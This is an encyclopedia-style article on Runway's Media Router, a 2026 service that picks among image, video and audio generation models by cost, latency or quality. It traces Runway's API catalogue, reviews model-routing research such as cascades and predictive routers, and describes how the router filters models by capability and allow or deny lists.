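# Runway Media Router: automatic choice among image, video and audio models

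## Runway and the market for generated images, video and audio

Media Router is a service for software developors that chooses which AI model should produce an image, a video or a piece of audio. Runway, a New York company best known for its own video models, launched it on 23 July 2026. The developer sends a request without naming a model, and Media Router picks one from a catalogue of models from Runway and its competitors. Customers can ask for the lowest cost, the best quality or the lowest latency (the time between sending a request and receiving the result), though descriptions of the service often present it as a way to find the cheapest model. In its technical documentation, Runway calls the service Model Router.

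### What developers buy

A generative media model is an AI model that produces images, video or audio, usually from a written description. The kind of output is called its modality. Models of the same modality can do different jobs, so they aren't always interchangeable. Among Runway's video models, Gen-4.5 works from text or a still image, Gen-4 Turbo needs an image, Aleph 2.0 edits existing footage (for example, to change the colour of a jacket), and Act-Two does motion capture.

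Most individuals use these models through a website or an app. A company that wants generated media inside its own product uses an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An online shop's software might send a product photograph, a sentence of instructions, and the length and shape of the video it wants. Because video takes time to generate, Runway's API first returns a task number, which the shop's software uses to check the task until the clip is ready.

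Runway charges developers in credits, which cost one US cent each. Under Runway's *API Pricing & Costs*, customers generally pay for video by the second, for images by the piece, and for audio by length or, for speech, by the number of characters in the script. A five-second clip from Gen-4.5, at 12 credits a second, costs 60 cents. Higher resolution usually raises the price, sound and reference material sometimes do, and several models have a minimum charge. In late November 2026, video rates ranged from 2 to 150 credits a second, so the choice of model can substantially affect the cost of ordering thousands of clips.

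### From one model to a catalogue of rivals

Runway opened its API on 16 September 2024 with one of its own models, Gen-3 Alpha Turbo, and initially gave access to selected partners, mainly large teams (Runway, 2024). The advertising group Omnicom was already using the API. Digital Media Wire, quoting TechCrunch, reported a waitlist and two plans, and described the model as a faster but less capable version of Runway's flagship at the time, Gen-3 Alpha.

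For a year, Runway's API offered only the company's own models. Runway's *API Changelog & Updates* (2026) lists the addition of an image model, Gen-4 Image, in May 2025, Act-Two in July and the first version of Aleph in August. On 23 September 2025, Runway added its first models from other companies, Google's video model Veo 3 and image model Nano Banana. It added speech from ElevenLabs two days later and Veo 3.1 on 15 October, almost four months before Runway's own Gen-4.5 became available on the API on 10 February 2026.

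The pace then picked up. The table gives the date on which each outside supplier first appears in Runway's changelog or catalogue.

| Supplier | First models on Runway's API | Output | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Veo 3, Nano Banana | Video, images | 23 September 2025 |
| ElevenLabs | Multilingual v2 | Speech | 25 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT Image 2 | Images | 23 April 2026 |
| Magnific | Precision Upscaler | Enlarged images | 19 May 2026 |
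| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 | Video | 28 May 2026 |
| Alibaba | HappyHorse 1.0 | Video | 29 May 2026 |
| MiniMax | Hailuo 3.0, since renamed MiniMax H3 | Video | 5 August 2026 |
| xAI | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | Video | 7 August 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Image | Images | 26 August 2026 |
| Bria | FIBO 1.5, FIBO Edit 1.5 | Images | 8 October 2026 |
| Ideogram | Ideogram 4.0 and 4.5 | Images | 12 October 2026 |
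| Kling | Kling 2.5 Turbo Pro, 3.0 and O3 | Video | 13 October 2026 |

Kling, the video model family of the Chinese company Kuaishou, reached Runway's developer API almost three months after Media Router did, so Media Router could not have chosen it at launch. Runway's other products had it sooner. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) lists four Kling models on 18 September for Runway MCP, a connector that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude order generations. The web app seems to have offered Kling months before that, though the evidence is weaker. *Runway API v1 updates*, the documentation of an unofficial service that works through people's Runway accounts, includes instructions for Kling 2.6 and Kling 3.0 Pro, apparently from March 2026. A statement that "Runway" offered Kling in early 2026 may therefore be true of the web app but not of the developer API.

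Runway has not always kept its promise to developers that new models arrive "on day zero", so it is safer to read the promise as an ambition. The same dates show that Kling 3.0 came to the API after its release, as did Gen-4.5, which Runway had unveiled about ten weeks earlier.

Runway offered about 30 models when Media Router launched. Of the 59 it listed in late October 2026, 27 are dated 23 July or earlier. Customers could also still use Gen-3 Alpha Turbo and the first Aleph, which Runway withdrew a week after the launch. Veo 3, which has since left the catalogue, was probably available too, because Runway was still adding a feature to it on 10 July. Of the 27 still listed, 11 generate or edit video, eight make images, six handle audio and two enlarge existing pictures or footage. Runway, Google and ByteDance each made six of them.

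In the three months after that, the catalogue roughly doubled, and almost all of the new entries came from other companies. Runway's own rose from six to nine with the addition of a talking avatar, a frame-rate converter and a tool that extends the brightness range of existing video. By late October, eight of the 27 video models were from Kling and four were from Runway.

### How long Gen-4.5 stayed in front

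In August 2025 The Information found Runway's Gen-3 Alpha in 22nd place in a text-to-video ranking kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Viewers compare two clips and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes produce an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess. Chinese companies held 14 of the top 20 places, with ByteDance first and third and Kling fifth and seventh. Versions of Veo or other Google video models took second, fourth and sixth. Gen-3 Alpha was no longer Runway's newest generation, but the newer Gen-4 Turbo, on the API since April, could not be included because it works only from an image. Within two months Runway was selling a Google video model to its own customers. The ranking may have influenced that decision, but this is guesswork.

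Gen-4.5 briefly put Runway in first place. According to The Decoder, it led the text-to-video ranking on 30 November 2025 with a score of 1247, ahead of Veo 3 at 1226, Kling 2.5 at 1225 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at 1206. Under the usual Elo formula, its 21-point lead over Veo 3 means that viewers would prefer Gen-4.5 in only about 53 of 100 comparisons. The ranking also left out sound, so it was of little help to customers who needed characters to speak. ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* (2025) pointed out that Gen-4.5 had beaten the silent versions of Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro.

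By the following spring, Gen-4.5 had fallen to eighth. The AI company Reka reproduced the Artificial Analysis ranking, in which Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 came first with a score of 1368, Seedance 2.0 second with 1271 and Kling 3.0 Pro third with 1248. Vidu Q3 Pro, directly above Gen-4.5, had 1221, so Gen-4.5 scored at most that. Reka's list is undated, but Reka wrote that HappyHorse had no public API, and Runway was selling HappyHorse through an API by 29 May 2026. The list must therefore be from before then, which means Gen-4.5 fell from first to eighth in six months at most.

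Gen-4.5's exact rank in December 2026 is uncertain, but it has probably dropped further. ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 has come out, and Alibaba has released WAN 3.0, while Gen-4.5 is still the newest text-to-video model that Runway has put on its own API. Runway still describes it as state-of-the-art in its catalogue.

### Why sell a competitor's model

A lead of a few months is a poor basis for a business that sells only its own model. Each time a rival moves ahead, some customers leave, and to win them back, the company must persuade them to rewrite their software. If Runway's catalogue already includes the rival's model, customers can switch to it without leaving, and Runway still charges them for using it.

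In *Workflow ownership over model exclusivity*, the research firm Sacra argues that a studio that already tests prompts and delivers clips through Runway gets more out of it once Veo 3 is there too, even though Google made the model. Rivals' models can also fill gaps. According to Sacra's company profile, Runway uses Veo for sound and dialogue, MiniMax's Hailuo for animation and Kling for keeping characters consistent from shot to shot.

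WaveSpeedAI, a competing API seller with its own interest in the matter, goes further and argues that customers stay for the workflow more than for any model. Prompt history, revisions, masks, brand assets and team review all accumulate in one product, which makes it hard to leave. This argument is persuasive for Runway's web app, where people edit and review their work, but less so for its API. Developers usually keep their prompts and files in their own systems, and switching to another API seller mostly means rewriting one integration, so Runway has to give them some other reason to stay.

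Runway's pitch to developers is that it saves them work. It says they do not want to become "part-time model researchers", and that teams often pick a model once and keep it long after a better choice exists. In its *Runway Dev* listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's cloud store, Runway also tells buyers that their legal and security staff need to review only one vendor instead of every model provider. For a large company, the shorter review may well be worth more than a few cents a clip.

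One objection to Runway selling other companies' models is that it weakens the advantage of owning its own. Sacra makes this case in *Runway API vs Fal.ai for Video*. Fal.ai offers developers hundreds of models through one integration and is strong on breadth and speed. But customers who specifically want the look or motion control of a Runway model have to deal with Runway, which keeps both the software margin and the customer relationship. Each rival model that Runway offers beside its own gives those customers an easy way to switch. Sacra contrasts this approach with that of Kling, whose product relies more on having a distinctive model.

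That contrast has since weakened, because Runway now sells developers nine of Kling's models, one more than in late October. Runway's own models are also less exclusive than its sales material suggests. Cloudflare's *RunwayML Gen-4.5* page offers that model, which once led the rankings, to developers on Cloudflare's platform for $0.12 a second, the same price Runway charges. The AWS Marketplace listing wrongly says that Runway's models are not available through any other API.

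In the first 20 days of November 2026, every new image or video model that Runway announced for its products came from another company, among them ByteDance, Google, OpenAI, Kling and Ideogram. This strongly suggests that Runway favors offering competitors' models alongside its own. It is harder to judge whether the strategy is profitable, because that depends on the margin Runway keeps when a customer picks Google's Veo over Runway's Gen-4.5, and the public price list shows only what customers pay.

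### Runway Dev

Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence* lists the company's three current platforms. Runway Creative offers editing and generation tools for individuals and teams, and Runway Robotics offers simulation for robot makers. Runway Dev is the developer platform and includes Media Router.

Runway has given two launch dates for Runway Dev in different versions of the same announcement. One version (Runway, 2026) gives the date as 8 July, describes a platform without Media Router, and promises that "an intelligent routing layer" is on the way. The other (Runway, 2026) is dated 23 July and adds a section on Media Router. Most of the remaining text is the same, including the opening claim that the platform launches "today" and the closing promise of a routing layer, which was outdated by the second version. Most likely, Runway launched Runway Dev on 8 July, added Media Router on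 23 July, and updated the old announcement and changed its date.

The launch on 8 July 2026 was more a relaunch than a beginning. The API had been open for almost two years, and Runway's changelog now lists entries from as early as May 2025 under the Runway Dev name. In July, Runway introduced a package for large companies, with a security certification, a commitment to 99.9% uptime, and indemnity for customers who face intellectual-property claims over the output.

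The simplest part of the package is the catalogue, where a developer names a model and can switch to another by editing one line of code. Recipes are multi-step jobs that Runway has built and that developers can run with a single request. One of them, Ad Localization, adapts an advertising image for another language while keeping the layout. Workflows let customers chain models and tasks into their own sequences, which also run with a single request. Characters are animated figures that talk with users in real time and can draw on a company's own information, for example in customer support or training.

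Runway names Adobe, ElevenLabs, Shutterstock, Figma Weave, Gamma and Silverside as companies whose teams use the platform. Runway also sells ElevenLabs' speech models. The more detailed examples are anonymous. They include a broadcaster where five people produce 800 to 1,000 advertisements a year, a retailer that generates more than 1,000 product shots a month, and a food delivery company that adapts its product videos into 27 languages. Runway offers all of these as examples of Workflows. They were already in the 8 July version of the announcement, before Media Router existed, so they are evidence of demand for generated media on a large scale, but not of how well automatic selection works.

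## Automatic choice between AI models before July 2026

### Gateways and routers

Until Media Router arrived, Runway Dev was a gateway, a single interface to many models in which the customer had to name the model. Fal, a rival API seller, works the same way. Fal's *Model APIs* offers more than 1,000 models for images, video, audio and 3D work, and each request has to name one, such as Google's image model Nano Banana 2. Fal handles the queue, billing and file hosting.

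A model router is software that chooses an AI model for each request. The payments company Stripe describes OpenRouter, which opened in early 2023, as a "gateway and routing platform". OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 models, mostly large language models (LLMs, the kind that write text). When a developer requests a particular LLM, OpenRouter acts as a gateway. Several companies may host that model, so OpenRouter still chooses whose servers will run it, based on price, speed and uptime. It calls this provider routing. If the developer enters "openrouter/auto" instead of a model's name, OpenRouter also chooses the model, and the response includes the name of the model used.

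In June 2026 this Auto Router ran on technology from another company, NotDiamond. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Router*, it chose from a curated set of models based on the type and complexity of the prompt. By late November OpenRouter had moved to a new engine, which first drops every model that the customer's rules exclude. A small, fast model then rates eleven aspects of the request, such as the kind of task, its difficulty and whether speed matters. Finally the router weighs those ratings against current prices and benchmark results, within a low, medium or high cost tier if the customer has set one. OpenRouter adds no fee for this, but warns that the default setting costs more per task than the old router did.

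The routing business was already valuable when Runway entered it. On 23 July 2026, the day Media Router launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that Stripe was in talks to buy OpenRouter for around $10 billion. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) noted that demand for switching between models was high because companies wanted to control their spending. Fortune (2026) attributed OpenRouter's growth mainly to developers experimenting with different models while building AI agents.

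The talks led to a deal, probably at a lower price. Stripe and OpenRouter announced it on 19 August without giving a figure. Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cites reports of $7.5 billion from the New York Times and more than $8 billion from Axios. Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026). In August OpenRouter (2026) had promised customers that its commitment to treating models equally would not bend to "any model, any provider, or any parent company". Runway would find that promise harder to make because it sells its own models through its router.

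### Cascades

One of the two main ways to build a router is a cascade, which sends the request to a cheap model, checks the answer, and moves up to a more expensive model only if the answer fails the check.

The best-known early cascade is FrugalGPT, which three Stanford researchers published in May 2023. GPT-4 then cost $30 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that it read, while GPT-J, a small open model, cost 20 cents. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, took 12 models from five providers and built cascades of three. A request goes through these steps:

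1. The first model in the list answers the question.
2. A scoring model, much smaller than any of the LLMs, reads the question and the answer and gives a reliability score between 0 and 1.
3. If the score is above the threshold for that LLM, the customer gets the answer and the process stops.
4. Otherwise the next LLM in the list tries, and the last one's answer stands.

The researchers trained the scoring model on questions with known answers. An optimiser then picked the three LLMs, their order and the thresholds to get the highest accuracy within a budget.

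In one test, models read financial headlines and judged whether each meant that the price of gold was going up, down, neither, or gave no indication. The resulting cascade started with GPT-J and accepted its answer only if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise it tried J1-Large, a model from AI21, with a threshold of 0.37, and then GPT-4. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything, and accuracy was 1.5% higher. Accuracy could improve because on about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a cheap model such as GPT-J was right.

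People more often quote FrugalGPT's other figure, a saving of up to 98%. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the two figures describe different settings of the same system. Both come from tasks with short answers that are either right or wrong, which makes the checking step unusually easy.

Whether a cascade saves money also depends on the gap between the models' prices. If the cheap model costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share p of the cheap model's answers pass the check, the average cost is c₁ + (1 − p)c₂, because every request goes to the cheap model and the failures also go to the expensive one. The cascade saves money only if p is greater than c₁/c₂. With GPT-J at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's price, a pass rate of 1% was enough. If the cheap model costs half as much as the expensive one, more than half of its answers have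 to pass, and the cost of checking raises that threshold. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) criticises cascades because each escalation needs a complete run of the larger model, so the savings shrink when the smaller one often fails.

### Predictive routers and the standard rule

A predictive router chooses a model before any model has run. Its builders collect many past requests, the output of several models for each, and a score for every output. They use this data to train the router to estimate how well each model would do on a new request. The router then calls only one model, so the customer never pays for a failed first attempt, but nobody checks the result.

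RouteLLM, the standard early example from 2024, chooses between one strong model and one weak one. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) describes its training data as 80,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, plus 120,000 synthetic examples. RouteLLM has four versions, ranging from a simple ranking based on similar questions to a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Each version estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and sends the question to that model if the probability is high enough. *RouteLLM* (2024) reported that this cut costs by more than half in some cases without lowering the quality of the answers.

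With more than two models, the usual rule is to choose the model m that maximises

q(x,m) − λc(x,m)

Here x is the request and m is one of the available models. q(x,m) is the router's estimate of m's output quality on that request, and c(x,m) is the cost of using m for it. λ (lambda) is a non-negative number that sets how much quality the customer would give up to save one unit of cost.

*Cost-Aware Routing for Efficient Text-To-Image Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the rule above. If a customer wants the highest average quality while keeping the average cost below a budget B, the best possible router follows this rule, and λ gets larger as the budget gets tighter. The cost can be in any unit, so the same rule works for seconds of waiting.

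Take three invented video models and one request, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Expected quality q | Cost c | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | $0.10 | 0.59 | **0.50** |
| B | 0.75 | $0.40 | **0.71** | 0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | $1.00 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The router picks model B at λ = 0.1, where a dollar is worth a tenth of a quality point, and model A at λ = 1, where a dollar is worth a whole point. It picks model C, the highest-quality of the three, only when λ is below about 0.08, because C's extra 0.05 of quality over B costs another 60 cents. The choice also depends on the request. If it were simple enough for model A to reach a quality of 0.74, the router would pick A even at λ = 0.1.

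The router always takes the model with the highest expected quality when λ is zero, and the cheapest allowed model, regardless of the request, when λ is very large. A customer who cares only about price therefore doesn't need to estimate the quality q, which is the difficult part of routing. They need only an up-to-date price list and a way to rule out models that can't do the job.

### How routers compare with simple baselines

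The k-nearest-neighbours method, or kNN, can estimate q with little compute. It turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar requests are close together. For a new request, it finds the most similar past requests and averages each model's results on them.

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, found that a well-tuned kNN router matched, and often beat, far more elaborate ones. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reported a similar result on five benchmarks. Trained routers improved on kNN by at most 0.006 on a measure of how reliably a router ranks models that answer correctly above models that don't. They also had no clear advantage on hard questions, where better predictions would help most.

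The largest comparison, *LLMRouterBench* (2026), covers 33 models, 21 datasets and more than 400,000 test cases. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports average scores from LLMRouterBench. Picking a model at random scored 48.79, always using the best single model scored 68.01, and the best router scored 71.94. RouterDC, a trained router, scored 61.33, which is lower than always using the best single model. Several recent methods, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

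A perfect router that knew in advance which models would answer correctly would have scored 91.64, almost 20 points more than the best actual router. No actual router could close that gap completely, because with 33 models, one will sometimes be right by luck, which a router can't predict.

These scores measure only accuracy. A router that adds only four points may still be worth having if it gets the same accuracy for less money, which was the main attraction of FrugalGPT and RouteLLM. The most useful comparison for a buyer is with the best single model at a similar price, since it is easy to beat a random choice or cost less than the most expensive model.

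### The router in ChatGPT

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose between them. This was the general public's first large-scale experience of routing. The router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needed tools, and direct instructions such as a request to think hard. At the same time, OpenAI removed older models from the menu.

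Users complained almost immediately that the answers had got worse, and many wanted the earlier model GPT-4o back. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the switch between models had been broken for part of launch day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users and, within about a week, let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. In December 2025 it ended automatic routing for users on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, who then got the fast model unless they asked for the reasoning one.

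On that first day, users could not easily tell a faulty router from a bad model. Developers who buy routing through an API can tell more easily if each response includes the name of the model that produced it, as OpenRouter's responses do.

### Routing between image models

Research on images started later than research on text. Li and colleagues, who derived the rule above, also tested it in 2025 on nine ways of making an image. These included different models, as well as one model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), running for different numbers of steps. Such models turn random noise into a picture gradually, and each step takes computation. The idea was that "a white and empty wall" needs fewer steps than "a colorful park with a crowd".

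The study used 18,384 captions from the COCO dataset and 97,841 prompts written by real users, from DiffusionDB. Every option produced four images for each prompt, and automatic measures scored them for sharpness, attractiveness, match with the prompt and likely human preference. The router was trained on 80% of the prompts and tested on 10%. Running it took less than a thousandth of the computation that the smallest image model needed.

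The router did at least as well as every individual option that used the same amount of computation, but some of the reduction in computation had little to do with routing. Li and colleagues report that the router matched the sharpness of SDXL at 100 steps with 0.13% of the computation. Using Infinity, the smallest model in the pool, for every image would have reduced computation just as much, because Infinity needs 1.5 trillion operations per image and SDXL needs 1,197 trillion. Infinity's images were also sharper than SDXL's, at 0.131 against 0.126.

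The results for attractiveness are a better test. Among the nine options, the best single choice on the DiffusionDB prompts was Lightning, a faster version of SDXL, with a score of 7.010. The router scored 7.042 with the same amount of computation, while choosing the best option for every prompt would have scored 7.385. Routing therefore achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement. Adding a stronger model, FLUX.1-dev, raised the router's best score to 7.109, with 25 times Lightning's computation. The paper calls FLUX the best single model at 6.98, although its results put Lightning ahead.

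*OctoT2I* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers its own evidence about what each image model does well. For example, it sends "a photo of a snowboard" to a small, fast model and a request for five hamburgers to a model that is better at counting. The system scored 0.96 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for.

*Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) tested how much of such a score comes from choosing well. A much simpler method, which generates repeatedly with one model and selects a result with an automatic checker, reached 0.962. OctoT2I's routing therefore didn't make the images more accurate, but it reached the same accuracy with about 2.5 times less computation. Switching models can still improve accuracy when one model almost never gets a certain kind of image right, because retrying won't help there.

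### Why video is harder

Video prices give customers a strong reason to route. *TasteRoute* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites prices ranging from about $0.30 to $24 a minute for high-definition video made from a still image. But these prices also make mistakes expensive. In a 2023 example from Chen and colleagues, answering a customer-service question with GPT-4 cost about six cents. A five-second clip from Runway's Gen-4.5 costs ten times that, and the customer has to wait for it.

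Cascades, which try a cheaper model first, are a poor fit for video. If a cascade tries a 20-cent clip before a 60-cent one, a third of the cheap clips have to pass for it to break even. Checking the clips is also difficult because there is no single right answer. Wang (2026) points out in *VidRouteBench* that judging a clip means running another AI model over its frames, after the customer has already paid for the clip. Wang's router therefore chooses a model before anything is generated.

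Tam and colleagues measured how much the checking matters. They collected 394 requests, about half of them based on prompts by professional video creators, and had 30 video generators produce 3,128 clips between them. Nine people judged whether the clips were acceptable and ranked them. The researchers then tested how often different routers picked the viewers' favourite, with a limit of $2 a clip:

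| Method | Picked the favourite |
|---|---|
| OctoT2I's method, adapted to video, with automatic checks | 33.6% |
| Cascade modelled on FrugalGPT | 38.2% |
| kNN | 39.7% |
| Trained predictive router | 42.0% |
| OctoT2I's method with human judgments as the check | 58.0% |

The same system went from last place to first when human judgments replaced the automatic checks. Customers can't have people review every attempt, so for now predicting quality in advance seems the better approach for video. These predictions are still not very accurate, and the trained router's lead over kNN is small.

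Routing is also difficult because viewers disagree about what is good. When at least one of two people comparing a pair of clips had found one of the clips unacceptable, they preferred the same clip 83–85% of the time. When both clips were free of faults, agreement fell to 57% for video made from text and 62% for video made from an image, compared with 50% expected by chance. A person's favourite matched that of the rest of the group in only 34–55% of cases. A router that learns from average ratings can help customers avoid bad clips, but those ratings give it much less information for choosing among good ones.

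Tam and colleagues also trained a router on each person's choices. With limits of $1 to $2 a clip, it cost 8–12% less than the most expensive alternative and predicted that person's taste more accurately than the other routers. The saving was a side effect of these nine people liking some of the cheaper models. The person's favourite was too expensive in about 20% of cases with a limit of 50 cents a clip, but almost never with a limit of $1.50.

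Google's Veo 3.1 Lite was the best overall model for text-to-video, but Seedance 2.0 Mini led on close-ups of faces, Kling 2.5 Pro on animals, and Grok Imagine on camera movement and written text. On text-to-video requests, always using the best overall model picked the favourite 36.6% of the time. Using a table of the best model for each subject raised this to only 37.0%, while the trained router reached 39.9%.

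Wang's results seem more encouraging. The study covers 27,110 clips from 16 options, each an open video model at a particular setting. The most expensive option costs about 120 times as much as the cheapest. The router clearly beat the best fixed mix of options, by 0.188 on Wang's quality scale. A router trained on scrambled data gained only 0.010, so the improvement was not an artifact of the method. But the quality scores come from an automatic measure that agrees with human preferences only 68.7% of the time, and Wang describes the report as preliminary.

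Wang found almost no predictable pattern in which model suited which prompt when running the same analysis on 12 closed commercial models, each at a single setting. Wang attributes the open models' gain largely to recognising prompts for which a cheaper setting was good enough. The closed models are closer to what Runway sells than the open ones are. These results and the small gains in Tam's study suggest that a router for commercial video models can save money more reliably than it can improve quality, at least while it relies on the prompt alone.

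The same person may want sharpness in an advertisement and a close match with the script in a teaching video. A router with one overall quality score can easily send both to the same model, though the best model for each may differ. When Wang scored clips on 12 measures, such as sharpness, movement and match with the prompt, nine of the 16 options came first on at least one.

New models pose a different problem because a router has no record of how they perform. In Wang's experiment, when a new model was tested on a few dozen prompts and its average score was used for every request, the router did worse than it would have without the new model, because it began choosing a cheap and occasionally good model for everything. Comparing the new model with familiar ones on the same prompts worked better, but recovered only about 4% of the benefit of full testing. The exact figures are unstable because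 they rest on five models, but the problem is serious for a catalogue like Runway's, which doubled in three months.

### Was Media Router the first?

Runway introduced Media Router as "the world's first model router for generative media models" and said that media had never had an equivalent to the routing available for LLMs. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Li and colleagues had described and tested a router for image models a year earlier. Tam and colleagues also mention PAK-UCB, a 2025 method for choosing an image generator according to the prompt.

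Those were research projects, and Runway may have meant products that customers can buy, but at least one of those existed too. In a blog post dated 17 March 2026, the video service VideoGenAI (2026) advertised that it sent each prompt to the video model that suited it best. On another page, online by 19 April, it said that the router picked between several models, including Runway's. VideoGenAI also offered an API on its more expensive plans, which let developers choose Gen-4.5 themselves instead of leaving the choice to the router.

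VideoGenAI claimed to nearly match the best model's quality for less than half the price, but the claim deserves little weight because it was based on the company's own test with 12 prompts. The pages are good evidence that the company offered automatic selection among video models four months before Runway did, but not of how well it worked or how many people used it.

The subtitle of Runway's announcement makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that Media Router is the "first preference-optimized" router for generative media. VideoGenAI handled only video, said in March that it did not yet offer voiceover, and did not advertise a choice between cost, speed and quality. Media Router may be the first commercial service to route image, video and audio requests through one API according to each customer's preferences, but Runway offers no survey of the market to support this.

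## The July 2026 launch: how Media Router picks a model

Media Router handled video, images and audio from its launch on 23 July 2026. Runway calls it "preference-optimized", meaning only that the router follows the preference the customer has set. The term may mislead readers who know machine learning, where preference optimization usually means training a model on people's judgments of its output.

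According to Runway's *Model Routers*, every request goes through the same two stages. The router first narrows the catalogue to the eligible models, which are those that can do the job and are allowed by the customer's rules. It then picks one of them based on the customer's preference.

### Saving a configuration

A customer begins by saving a configuration, a named set of routing rules. Suppose an online shop wants short video banners with sound. It could save these rules in Runway's developer portal:

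| Setting | The shop's choice |
|---|---|
| Configuration ID | shop-banners |
| Models | Allow list: Gemini Omni Flash, Kling 3.0 Standard |
| Optimization preference | Cost |
| Price ceiling for video | 120 credits |

According to Runway's *Configuring a Model Router*, the shop can later change any part of the configuration except its ID. Only the ID appears in the shop's own software, so the shop can change the rules without changing its code. It can also save as many configurations as it likes. Runway's example is a creative app with one configuration for drafts, tuned for latency, and another for final exports, tuned for quality.

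Developers can also create configurations through the API, where only the ID is required. According to Runway's API specification, the default settings allow every model and set the preference to cost. Developers who accept the defaults therefore get a router that favors cheap models, which may be one reason why people describe Media Router that way. A code sample in the specification names a configuration "Preview (fast)" but sets its preference to cost. The name is only a label, so developers who copy the sample will get a router that prioritizes cost over speed.

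### Sending a request

The shop's software then sends a request like this one:

```
POST /v1/generate/video

configId: shop-banners
input:
    promptText:  Snow falling past a shop window at night
    aspectRatio: 16:9
    resolution:  720p
    duration:    5
    audio:       true
```

The request doesn't name a model. The shop asks for a video by using the address in the first line. Images and audio have separate addresses, so one configuration can serve all three. For audio, the customer also has to specify whether the text is a script to read aloud or a description of a sound.

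Developers normally have to write each request for a specific model. Gen-4.5, for example, takes a clip's aspect ratio as 1280:720. Media Router accepts the general form 16:9 and converts it to the format required by the model it picks.

The common request form leaves out some features of individual models. In August 2026, a routed video request could include at most four reference images, two videos and one audio clip. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three extra videos and three audio clips when a developer calls it directly to edit footage. Routed image requests had no setting for rendering quality, although OpenAI's GPT Image 2 offers low, medium and high. Developers who need such features must call the model directly, which Runway also recommends for any job that should always run on the same model.

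### The procedure

In pseudocode, Runway's specification amounts to this:

```
config = the saved configuration with this ID
pool   = all models in the catalogue

keep models that offer the requested output and features
keep models whose limit fits the length of the prompt
keep models that accept the supplied images, video or audio
keep models that the allow list or deny list permits
keep models whose estimated cost is within the ceiling

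if pool is empty:
    return an error with the survivors of each filter

rank pool by config.preference        # cost, latency or quality
model = first in the ranking

if this is a dry run:
    return the model and its estimated cost

start generating with the model
return the task number, the model and its estimated cost
```

A model has to pass all five filters, so their order doesn't change which models remain. The order does affect which filter is identified as the cause when none remain.

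Both models on the shop's allow list pass for the five-second banner. Runway's changelog lists Gemini Omni Flash at 10 credits a second and Kling 3.0 Standard at 13 with sound, so the banner would cost 50 credits with Gemini and 65 with Kling. If the router is set to prefer lower cost, it should pick Gemini Omni Flash.

### What a model can do

Video models differ so much in what they accept that the same request may be routine for one and impossible for another. Runway compares three of them in a guide for developers who use AI coding agents. For video made from text, the limits are:

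| Model | Clip length | Shapes and sizes | Longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | 2–10 seconds | 1280:720 or 720:1280 | 1,000 characters |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 3–10 seconds | 1280:720 or 720:1280 | 4,000 characters |
| Seedance 2.0 | 4–15 seconds | 24 options, up to 4K | 3,500 characters |

Gen-4.5, Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash can all make a five-second landscape clip from a short prompt. Of the three, only Gen-4.5 can make a two-second clip, and only Seedance 2.0 can make a 12-second one. Only Gemini Omni Flash can take a 3,800-character prompt, so none of them can make a 12-second clip from a prompt that long.

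Without the capability filter, a router that always chose the cheapest model would often send that model requests it has to reject. The filter depends on an accurate record of every model's limits, which Runway has to update whenever it adds or changes a model.

Customers can exclude models by accident when they fill in optional fields. If the shop asks for sound, only models that produce sound remain. If it asks for silence, the router drops any model whose sound cannot be switched off. If it leaves the field out, both kinds stay eligible and the chosen model's default applies. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 produce sound by default, so a shop that omits the field could receive clips with sound one week and silent ones the next because the router switched models.

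Models that pass the filter can still differ in quality. Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Lite, which Runway added on 1 October, offers 1080p by generating the clip at 720p and enlarging it. Runway does not explain whether the router treats an enlarged clip as equivalent to one generated at 1080p. If it does, a customer who asks for 1080p at the lowest cost may get an enlarged 720p clip.

### Allow lists and deny lists

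An allow list names the only models that the router may use. The shop's list of two models will stay the same after Runway adds 20 more to the catalogue. A deny list names only the models to avoid, so every new model becomes eligible when it launches. Runway's internal name for this mode is "allow_new_except". A configuration with no list works like an empty deny list.

With an allow list, a company can test each model before customers see its output, and have its lawyers check the terms. But the list goes out of date unless somebody maintains it. Runway argued for Media Router by saying that teams pick a model once and keep it too long, and a neglected allow list brings that problem back. An allow list with a single model is nearly the same as naming the model in the code.

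An allow list can also shrink without the customer changing it. Runway withdrew Gen-3 Alpha Turbo and the first Aleph on 30 July, so a configuration that allowed only those two would presumably have had no eligible model.

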